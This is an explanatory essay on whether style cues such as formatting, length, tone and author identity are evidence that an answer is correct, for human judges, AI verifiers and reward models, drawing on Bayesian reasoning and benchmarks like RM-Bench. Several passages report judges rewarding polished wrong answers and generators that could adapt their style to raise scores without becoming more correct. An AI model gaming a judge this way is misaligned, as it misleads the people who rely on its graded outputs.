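# Whether Style Is Evidence That an Answer Is Correct

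## What style cues are and what it means to call them spurious

A style cue is a feature of an answer that can change while the answer's claims and steps stay the same, such as the author's name, a tidy layout or a confident tone. People rely on style cues when they cannot check an answer, and AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers also respond to them. A style cue can be more common in correct answers than in wrong ones even if it plays no part in making them correct. Much of the argument about style cues concerns whether and how a judge may use such a cue.

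### Generators, judges and verdicts

The generator is the model that writes the answers, and the judge is the person or model that assesses them. One kind of judge is the verifier, which *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model that takes a problem and a response and returns a verdict on correctness without a reference answer. The paper scores verifiers on their true positive rate, which is the share of correct responses they accept, and their true negative rate, which is the share of wrong responses they reject. A reward model is closely related to a verifier. Developers train it to score answers, often using people's choices between pairs of answers, and then use the scores to select a generator's outputs or to train the generator.

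The simplest use of a verdict is to accept or reject an answer. Another is to pick the best of several. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to write solutions to grade-school math problems and a second to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimate. Which answer is picked can greatly affect the results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks, so a perfect verifier choosing among those attempts would score 98.9%.

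Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the generator, which is then called the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and trained with a Qwen3-8B judge that compares answers in pairs. In this setup, the judge's tendencies influence the answers it later judges.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large generator worked better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often used "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. They also labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, so some solutions with flawed reasoning counted as correct. Most of the experiments that follow use "correct" in the same sense.

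### Source identity, presentation and reasoning style

Source identity is who or what wrote the answer, whether the judge learns it from a label or recognises it from the writing. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to mark the writing quality of four unpublished texts, written without AI help, from 0 to 10. Only the filename varied. One version had a neutral name, and the others named a person (Sergey or Chen) or a chatbot. Average marks moved by a tenth or two of a point, but on one document Claude Sonnet 5.5's average marks differed by 0.85 points between filenames, about 44% of the gap between its best-rated and worst-rated documents. The direction of the effect varied by model and by text. The experiment shows that a label can change a judge's marks, but because the models were marking writing quality, it doesn't test whether any label is correlated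 with correctness.

Presentation covers length, formatting, polish and tone. To study it, researchers need versions of an answer that differ only in presentation. These are hard to make because a rewrite can repair a weak step or drop a qualification without researchers noticing. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of models that judge research ideas, two annotators checked 320 pairs of original and rewritten ideas to see whether the research question, mechanism, method and contribution had stayed the same.

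Reasoning style is how reasoning sounds, not whether its steps are valid. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) counted kinds of words in the reasoning that language models produced when labelling classroom talk. "Therefore" and "because" were associated with correct reasoning, while "might", "could" and "I think" were more common in incorrect reasoning. But such words don't always reflect the process they suggest. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" in the reasoning of three models. These sentences appeared both before and after the model had settled on its answer, so "wait" doesn't reliably indicate that the model is still revising it.

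Written-out steps are harder to classify, because a judge who reads a worked answer takes in both the particular steps and the fact that steps are shown. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. It can change without changing whether the review is favourable. The word "not" scores high on necessity, because removing it may flip the meaning, but low on sufficiency, because its presence alone does not settle the meaning. A particular step in a proof behaves like "not", since altering it may break the proof but including it doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct.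 The bare fact that an answer shows some steps is closer to the director's name.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had raters judge answers to competition mathematics problems with and without the written justification. Nineteen undergraduates were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. Three language models that had to respond at once improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justification, but the same models reached 85.0% from the answer alone when they could reason first. The justification seems to have supplied working that the models would otherwise have had to do, and the students, who could do it themselves, gained nothing.

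An explanation can also persuade a judge without helping it tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models questions about images, each with a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation attached. Adding a plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. Their average ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Generic filler shaped like an explanation did not make the judges more lenient, so they were reacting to specific claims in support of the answer. Those claims were content that a judge could have checked against the image, but they mostly had the effect of style, raising acceptance of correct and wrong answers alike.

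### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 600 of them are correct. The base rate, the share of correct answers before anyone looks at a cue, is 60%. Suppose also that careful presentation appears in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful presentation | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| Careless presentation | 120 | 240 | 360 |
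| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Careful answers are then correct 75% of the time (480 of 640), and careless ones 33% of the time (120 of 360). A judge who knows nothing about the subject, but accepts every careful answer and rejects every careless one, judges 720 of the 1,000 answers correctly, compared with 600 for a judge who accepts everything.

The strength of the cue is its likelihood ratio: how often it appears in correct answers divided by how often it appears in wrong ones. For careful presentation this is 80/40, or 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it, which works on odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

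odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a correct answer start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of 2 gives 3, which is the 75% from the table. Careless presentation has a ratio of 20/60, or one third, which lowers the odds to 0.5, or 33%. A cue is evidence for correctness when its ratio is above 1 and evidence against it when the ratio is below 1.

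The conclusion depends heavily on the base rate, even though the ratio does not, as *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, points out for medical tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* works through a drug test with a ratio of 9.5, far stronger evidence than careful presentation, in a population where 3% use the drug. Someone who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user. Likewise, if only 10% of a generator's answers were correct, a carefully presented one would be correct about 18% of the time.

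High base rates cause a different problem. Zhu and colleagues note that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. With the cue from the example, and the same ratio of 2, a careless answer from this model is still correct 75% of the time, so rejecting careless answers would lower the rater's accuracy from 90% to 78%. The cue is still evidence and would help in choosing between a careful answer and a careless one, but here it is too weak on its own to justify rejecting an answer.

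A judge's verdict also has a likelihood ratio. For an acceptance, it is the share of correct answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. Averaged over the judges in Cai and colleagues' study, this ratio was about 1.33 without an explanation and 1.24 with a plain one. With the explanation, rejections were rarer and somewhat more informative. Using these judges to filter answers would have let more errors through with the explanation than without it, even though the judges could tell right from wrong about equally well in both cases.

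### Five meanings of "spurious"

Researchers who distrust style cues often call them spurious. The word has a settled meaning in statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable causes both of the correlated ones. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious. It is also stable, so someone could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

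Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They kept 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200 and added 16 from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 independently and compared their readings. They then applied the resulting categories to the papers they had not yet read, which added 222, for a total of 287. Only 12 of these relied on the causal meaning. The rest either gave no reason for calling a correlation spurious or gave one or more of these four: it did not generalise to new data (126 papers), it was irrelevant to the task (104), using it did harm (80), or a person doing the same task would not use it (53).

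Whether careful presentation is spurious depends on which meaning is used. It is spurious in the statistical sense, because tidying up a wrong answer leaves it wrong. More plausibly, a third factor, such as the generator's command of the subject, produces both the care and the correctness, as the moon produces both tide and light. The likelihood ratio is still 2, so careful presentation is still evidence that an answer is correct. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates the general point with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, although replacing it with another dish would not change any review's verdict. Written-out steps, however, can help cause a correct answer while the model is still producing it. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give final answers with no steps, its success rate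 fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Adding steps to a finished answer could not change whether it is correct.

Whether presentation is irrelevant depends on the task. Popov's judges were marking writing quality, so presentation was part of what they had to assess, which is not the case for a verifier of mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that an answer's true reward depends only on attributes such as factuality. It classes length and formatting as "spurious attributes" that may correlate with people's preferences, so under its definition presentation is spurious however predictive it is.

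Generalisation is the one meaning that measurement can settle, at least for a stated pool of answers. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put this meaning first in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They say that such correlations tend to change when the data change, and that a model that has learned one as a shortcut does well on standard benchmarks but struggles in harder settings. Suppose a second generator presents 80% of its answers carefully, whether they are right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so a judge who still uses the old ratio of 2 will be overconfident about every careful answer. Length can cause the same problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls length a well-known spurious feature in mathematical reasoning and reports that ordinary reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores, which would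 cause errors with any generator whose correct answers are long. Bell and Wang object that no correlation holds in every possible set of data, yet researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind.

If a cue is spurious only when a person wouldn't use it, careful presentation is hardly spurious. Popov cites James and Kjorstad (2026), who found that people perceive papers formatted in LaTeX, the typesetting system common in mathematics, as better. But people's use of a cue is weak support for it, since they may be mistaken too.

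Whether a cue is harmful depends on whose answers the judge rejects. In the running example, a judge who relies on presentation alone rejects 120 correct answers. If most of those came from people writing in a second language, many would call the cue harmful even though its ratio is still 2. Bell and Wang describe a real case of this kind. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, and filters that rely on this correlation also penalise innocent mentions of them. But presentation is not always to blame for misgrading. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by that margin.

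There are three views on how a judge should treat a style cue that predicts correctness without causing it. On the evidential view, a judge should use any style cue whose likelihood ratio differs from 1, in proportion to its strength. On the content-only view, a judge should ignore style and check the claims and steps, because the cue adds no information about correctness after a sound check. On the incentive view, a judge should use style cues only where authors do not adapt to the judge, because authors who adapt can raise their scores without making their answers more correct.

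## The case for treating style as evidence

Proponents of the evidential view argue that a rational judge uses all the evidence it has, and that style is evidence of correctness because competence and effort tend to produce both a correct answer and a careful presentation. They also argue that checking content takes a lot of work and is often incomplete, so a judge seldom knows enough about the content to make style cues redundant. If these claims are right, a judge that ignores style makes errors it could have avoided.

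### The requirement of total evidence

Philosophers call the opening claim the requirement of total evidence. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) states that a person should estimate the probability of a hypothesis given all the relevant evidence available. The usual defence is a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it.

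Schurz explains the proof with the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. It rains on 20% of days. Taking the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. On the 20% figure alone, taking it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so leaving it at home is better. But if an available barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95%, and otherwise it is 15%.

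Someone who will leave the umbrella at home whatever the barometer shows neither gains nor loses by looking, because the two possible chances of rain average out to the original 20%. But looking also allows a change of plan. If the barometer falls, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so the person takes it. Otherwise the expected value is −0.4, and the person still leaves it at home. Since the person changes plan only when doing so is better, looking can raise the expected value but can't lower it. The result holds for any utilities, and Schurz extends it to predictions scored for accuracy, such as a judge's verdicts.

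The theorem shows how a judge should use a weak cue. In the earlier example with a base rate of 90%, a rater who applied the theorem would lower its confidence in a careless answer to 75% but still accept it, so noticing the cue would do no harm.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion clearly false. Schurz replies that the counterexamples involve either costly information or an agent whose choice some past event has already predicted. For judges of answers, a more important condition is that their probabilities are reliable. Suppose only 10% of answers are correct and a judge believes that careful presentation has a likelihood ratio of 10, when it is really 2. The judge will accept careful answers and reject careless ones, and will be right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge that rejected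 everything.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Many judges can't assess the content at all. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other. He rejects the philosopher John Hardwig's view that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, but he accepts that most of what an expert says in support of a conclusion is esoteric, meaning that the layperson can't tell whether it is true. The layperson therefore rarely has what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires good reason to believe the expert's premises and to think that they support the conclusion.

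Indirect justification is easier to get. The novice observes how each expert argues, infers which one has more expertise, and concludes that this expert is more likely to be right. The case for treating style as evidence rests on the same inference, since knowing a subject well explains why someone writes well about it and also makes their conclusion more likely to be correct.

Goldman's main example is a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, and the other offers none. A novice can notice this without being able to assess the rebuttals. But this cue isn't purely stylistic, since removing the rebuttals would change what the expert claimed. Quick, smooth replies are closer to a style cue, and Goldman trusts them much less because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He says that stylistic polish is not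 a true indicator of expertise.

Goldman gives more weight to who is speaking. When a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Credentials, interests and track records are facts about the speaker.

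Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five because a novice can sometimes check them. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can conclude that this person has expertise. A judge can test a style cue in much the same way, by waiting until it is known which answers in a batch are right and then counting how often the cue appeared in the right ones and the wrong ones. Without such a count, belief in the cue may be just prejudice.

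### When ease of reading is a sign of truth

People more often judge a statement true when it feels easy to take in, an experience psychologists call processing fluency. A statement feels easier if people have met it before, if it stands out clearly from its background, or if it rhymes. For example, "Birds of a feather flock together" seems truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that relying on fluency is justified as long as most of the statements a person encounters are true, though researchers have often treated it as a bias.

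Their argument uses Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements that the person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. P(fluent | true) then equals P(fluent | false), so P(true | fluent) = P(true). If 90% of the statements someone has encountered are true, then 90% of the fluent ones are too.

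But this assumption sets the likelihood ratio of fluency to 1, so fluency provides no evidence beyond the base rate. In Reber and Unkelbach's illustration, 90% of fluent statements are true and people call 60% of them true, which makes their judgments 58% accurate (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). That is better than chance, but accepting every fluent statement would be 90% accurate.

Reber and Unkelbach offer separate, speculative reasons for thinking that the ratio is above 1. There is one true figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and experiments suggest that coherent material is easier to process. These are reasons to trust fluency that comes from repetition or coherence, but not fluency that comes from a clear typeface or a tidy layout, which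 can make any statement easier to read.

### Whether a cue carries over to new authors

Reber and Unkelbach name product marketing and political campaigns as exceptions, because the claims people hear repeatedly in those settings may well be false. Style cues have the same weakness, since what makes a cue informative for one group of authors may be missing in another. A neat layout may take a student an evening's work and a language model almost none, so it is a sign of effort only in the student's answer.

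Defenders of the evidential view can reply that judges should relearn the ratio for each population, and people do adjust in this way. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which every easy-to-read statement in a training phase was false and every hard-to-read one was true. Participants then judged hard-to-read statements more likely to be true. The reversal held even when the ease came from colour contrast during training and from repetition in the test.

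People can also discount a cue when they know what produced it. German students did better than American students when asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people, because many had heard only of San Diego, and newspapers write more about large cities. But people don't conclude that Chernobyl is large, since they know why they have heard of it. Similarly, a judge that knows a template produced the layout can ignore the layout.

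This reply depends on feedback, however. Unkelbach's participants knew which training statements were true. A judge evaluating a new generator without any answers of known correctness cannot estimate the new ratio, and should assume it is closer to 1 than the old ratio was.

### Counting a cue twice

If an answer's careful presentation helps convince a judge that its reasoning is sound, and the judge then gives the answer further credit for presentation, the judge has counted the presentation twice.

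Goldman works out when a second opinion adds evidence. If experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, the likelihood ratio of their two beliefs together is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

If Y is as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X and gives the example of a guru's devoted followers. A judge's impression of the content can reflect the presentation in the same way. If a judge treats that impression as a separate cue with a ratio of 2, its confidence in a careful answer from the earlier example rises to 86% when it should stay at 75%.

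A defender of the evidential view can say that this misapplies the view, because a judge using all the evidence would ask how much its impression of the content adds once it has taken the presentation into account. The defender is right, but this is hard to do by introspection. Reber and Unkelbach report that people seem unable to tell what made something easy to process, so a judge probably can't tell how far the layout has influenced its reading. It is safer to use checks that would catch a wrong answer however well it is presented, such as redoing a calculation or running the code.

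### Ordering checks and giving verdicts

A judge can also use style to decide what to check. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (January 2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. People had been asking for his opinion of a paper on graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks have the same structure. He hadn't read it, and its author later withdrew the claim because of a bug.

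Some of Aaronson's ten signs concern style, such as authors not using TeX, on which LaTeX is built, or waxing poetic about practical consequences and philosophical implications. Others concern content, such as an approach that conflicts with a known impossibility result or would prove something much stronger that may be false. It takes an expert to apply the sign he calls decisive in many cases, which is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He leaves out the authors' identity because of the danger of elitism, but admits that it plays some role in what people read.

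Aaronson estimates that at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs fail the TeX test, and names the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover among the few people with real breakthroughs who also fail it. If 2% of real breakthroughs came without TeX, the likelihood ratio would be 2/60 for a paper without TeX and 98/40, or about 2.5, for a paper with it. The absence of TeX would then be strong evidence against a paper and its presence only weak evidence for one, at least for the human authors Aaronson had in mind.

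He doesn't treat the signs as conclusive, because a paper can fail some of them and be right, or pass them all and be wrong. Someone may still have to read it. Using style to choose what to check, rather than as the final judgment, can make a large difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a judge that accepted the careful ones and rejected the rest judged about 720 correctly. Suppose a judge has time to check 360 answers thoroughly and accepts the others unread. If it picks the 360 at random, it will judge about 744 correctly on average. If it checks the 360 careless answers, it will judge about 840 correctly.

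A judge may not do the checking, though, if an easy cue is available. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) models a juror who finds evidence tiring to study. The juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour, and thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A wrong decision reduces the juror's payoff by 100. Studying an easy piece of evidence reduces it by 5 and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. Studying a hard piece reduces it by 35 and shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

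| Evidence studied | Chance of error | Juror's expected loss, including effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50 |
| Easy only | 30% | 35 |
| Hard only | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 |

The juror does best by studying only the easy evidence, and is wrong 30% of the time. If the court excludes that evidence, the juror studies the hard evidence and is wrong only 10% of the time. Good's theorem still holds for the juror, who is better off with the easy evidence available. But other people suffer most of the harm from the errors, while the juror's own burden is the effort of studying. A judge that looks only at an answer's presentation because checking is tiresome or expensive creates the same problem for anyone who relies on its verdicts.

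Lester and colleagues prove that excluding evidence can't improve decisions when the pieces are complementary, meaning that each improves decisions more alongside the others than alone, provided that studying them together takes no more effort than studying them separately. That result doesn't apply to the example of 1,000 answers, where presentation and checks are partly substitutes: presentation adds 120 correct verdicts on its own but only 96 on top of the 360 checks. A better argument for treating style as evidence is that the model assumes a court can't make a juror study the evidence. If whoever runs the judge can require it to redo every calculation, there is less reason to hide the presentation.

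### The cost to correct authors who write plainly

If a judge reads the most polished papers first and runs out of time before reaching the rest, a correct but plainly written paper goes unread, which has the same effect as rejecting it.

Schurz discusses a similar problem in hiring. A woodworking factory needs someone strong, and men are stronger on average. If the factory uses sex as a criterion, a very strong woman has a worse chance of getting the job. The factory can avoid this by testing applicants' strength, since sex then adds no information. If it can't test them, using sex raises the expected quality of the person hired, but some applicants lose to less able ones. Schurz measures this unfairness by counting the pairs in which the less competent candidate is preferred. He argues that choosing at random would usually increase the unfairness and lower the expected quality, and that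 the remedy is to get more directly relevant information.

By that measure, style does well in the earlier example. If a reader is given one correct and one wrong answer at random, chooses the more carefully presented one, and tosses a coin when they are equally careful, the reader picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice is always random. But a correct answer with careless presentation loses to a wrong one 70% of the time, which is worse than under random choice, compared with 20% for a correct answer with careful presentation.

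Roush, in *Epistemic Justice and the Principle of Total Evidence*, accepts that using a true generalisation about how identity relates to reliability can wrong a speaker, but argues that following the principle of total evidence encourages justice towards speakers. On the evidential view, this means that a judge should treat a plain style as a reason to look further, and give the style less weight as they learn more about the content. This helps plain writers only if the judge does look further. One way to ensure that is to reserve some checks for plainly presented answers chosen at random, which would also help the judge notice when the likelihood ratio had changed.

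## The case for judging content alone

Supporters of judging content alone argue that it is fairer, because a judge that ignored style would treat plain and polished writers alike. Style does not make an answer correct, and they argue that it adds no further evidence once the content has been properly checked. They can also point to experiments in which judges give style far more weight than it deserves.

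### The same content, the same verdict

If someone rewrites a wrong proof in elegant prose, the proof is still wrong. A judge of correctness should therefore give the original and the rewrite the same verdict. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of requirement into a definition. They write Z for whatever should not affect a prediction, which here is the style, and X(z) for the text as it would have been with style z and everything else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all styles z and z′ (ignoring cases of probability zero),

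f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Invariance mainly protects a judge when the link between style and correctness changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the rule of accepting careful answers and rejecting careless ones was right 720 times. Suppose a second generator also gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, but carefully presents 40% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, perhaps because it elaborates most when unsure. The same rule would then be right only 320 times. A judge that looked only at content would do equally well with both generators, if their errors were equally easy to find.

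Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using models that predicted whether readers would find a review helpful. In the training data, they made positive reviews tend to be unhelpful and negative ones helpful, then varied this link in the test data. An ordinary model learned the link and did worse than chance when the test data reversed it strongly enough. The researchers also trained models with a penalty for predictions that varied with sentiment. These did much better when the link reversed, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, where the link would have helped.

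Invariance can also discard information that is useful everywhere. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the added detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance if the association is "purely spurious" and some further conditions hold, but not in general. Joshi and colleagues argue that language tasks more often involve features like the word "not", which affect the label. Requiring invariance therefore makes much more sense for tidy layout than for written-out steps.

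In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, annotators checked 320 rewritten research ideas. They found that 93.1% kept their scientific substance and that 90.9% seemed to be of the same quality as before. A judge that scores a few rewrites differently from the originals may therefore be right to do so.

An invariant judge can still accept careful answers more often than careless ones. A judge that checked the 1,000 answers perfectly would accept 75% of the careful ones and 33% of the careless ones, even though rewriting an answer in a different style would never change its verdict. Forcing the two rates to be equal would make it less accurate. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their training penalties discard too much information when the content and the feature to be ignored have a common cause. Competence would be such a cause if it produced both sound steps and careful presentation.

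A judge can also be invariant and still be bad, since one that accepts everything gives every rewrite the same verdict. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the correct label. For example, a judge of proofs should keep its verdict when only the typeface changes, but should reject a valid proof once a changed sign makes it invalid.

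### Informativeness and invariance

A defender of the evidential view can accept all this and still treat the original style as a clue to whether the answer is correct. Eisenstein distinguishes two properties. A feature is informative if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. The label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature would not change the label.

In his restaurant reviews, the word "pizza" helps predict the verdict, even though changing the word would not change the verdict. Suppose half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and let α, a number between −1 and 1, measure how far reviewers favour pizza. The favourable share of pizza reviews is then (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.5, that share is 75%, the same as the share of careful answers that are correct in the earlier example.

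A word or symbol can also affect whether an answer is correct without predicting correctness on its own. Suppose reviewers say equally often that the food "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" or "wasn't disappointing". "Great" appears in one favourable sentence and one unfavourable one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and predicts nothing on its own. The same is true of "wasn't". But changing either word reverses the meaning. Similarly, a minus sign in a calculation can appear equally often in correct and wrong answers, even though changing it would make a correct answer wrong.

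Correctness can therefore be invariant to a cue that is still informative by its likelihood ratio, so the content-only view needs a further reason to ignore such a cue. Eisenstein gives one, arguing that word and topic frequencies are more likely than word meanings to change from one set of texts to another. Among reviewers who preferred sushi, α might be −0.5, with only 25% of pizza reviews favourable, but "delicious" would still be praise.

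### What a check leaves for style to add

Another reason to ignore style is that a judge may already know everything it could reveal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes this argument about expertise in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each assert something surprising about rocks. A listener has good reason to believe the geologist more readily. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the listener can follow them and has verified the references, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

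One piece of evidence screens off another if someone who has the first learns nothing more from the second. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. For a judge of answers, the content screens off style if

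P(correct | content, style) = P(correct | content)

"Content" here has to mean what the judge has established about the content, since merely having the text in front of it isn't enough. Suppose a judge checks part of each of the 1,000 answers. The check never faults a correct answer, and it catches half of the wrong ones, however they are presented. These are the answers that pass:

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
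|---|---|---|---|
| Careful presentation | 480 | 80 | 86% |
| Careless presentation | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| All answers that pass | 600 | 200 | 75% |

The condition fails because an answer that passes the check has a 75% chance of being correct, while a carefully presented answer that passes has an 86% chance. If the check were complete, only the 600 correct answers would pass, and presentation would add no evidence of correctness.

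But even this partial check removes most of the practical value of style. To get as many verdicts right as possible, a judge should accept any answer that is more likely to be correct than wrong. The careless answers that pass the check are correct exactly 50% of the time, so rejecting them gains nothing. If the check caught more than half of the wrong answers, the judge should accept every answer that passed, regardless of presentation. Style would still help the judge choose between two answers that both passed.

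This depends on the generator being fairly accurate. If only 10% of the answers were correct, presentation would still affect some verdicts whenever the check caught between 78% and 96% of the wrong ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that a single flaw can make an argument completely wrong, just as it can a proof, and that a partial evaluation may miss that flaw.

Yudkowsky accepts that reliance on authority never quite disappears. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging how strong a step is may require intuitions that the listener lacks. He also assumes that the listener can understand the argument. Screening off therefore does little to help Goldman's novice, who can't check most of what the experts say.

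### How much weight judges give to style

The arguments so far concern ideal judges. In practice, many reward models have relied on style enough to prefer wrong answers to correct ones. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this. For questions in chat, mathematics and code, the researchers used GPT-4o, then a leading model, to write a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt. They also included safety prompts. Each response appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

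Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. Three are easy because the correct response is more elaborate, three match in style, and three are hard because the wrong response is more elaborate. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

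The reward model with the best average score in 2024 chose the correct response in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of those with matching styles and 46.6% of hard ones, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On hard mathematics comparisons, it was correct only 28.4% of the time. Style may not explain all of these errors. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, so a concise correct solution may have shown less of its working than the detailed wrong solution beside it.

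Reward models have since improved on this benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models, the best of which scored 97.6% on easy comparisons and 93.5% on hard ones. The smallest scored 90.3% and 54.8%. The best model also did much better than the smallest when the styles matched, at 96.9% against 78.0%, so it was better at judging content as well as less swayed by style.

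Reward models trained less carefully still depend on style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a standard set of preference data, and it scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones. Reweighting the training examples to reduce the bias raised its score by 14.2 points on hard comparisons but lowered it by 14.0 on easy ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed. The model depended less on style but was no better at judging content. RM-Bench also varies only length and formatting, so it misses other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' styles among those still present in leading reward models.

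Low scores on hard comparisons don't by themselves prove that a judge gives style too much weight. RM-Bench pairs every style with every other, so style is no evidence of correctness there (its likelihood ratio is 1), and a judge could do badly because it learned a cue that was useful elsewhere. But the training data seem to justify giving style only a small weight. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work that found that people chose the longer response 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

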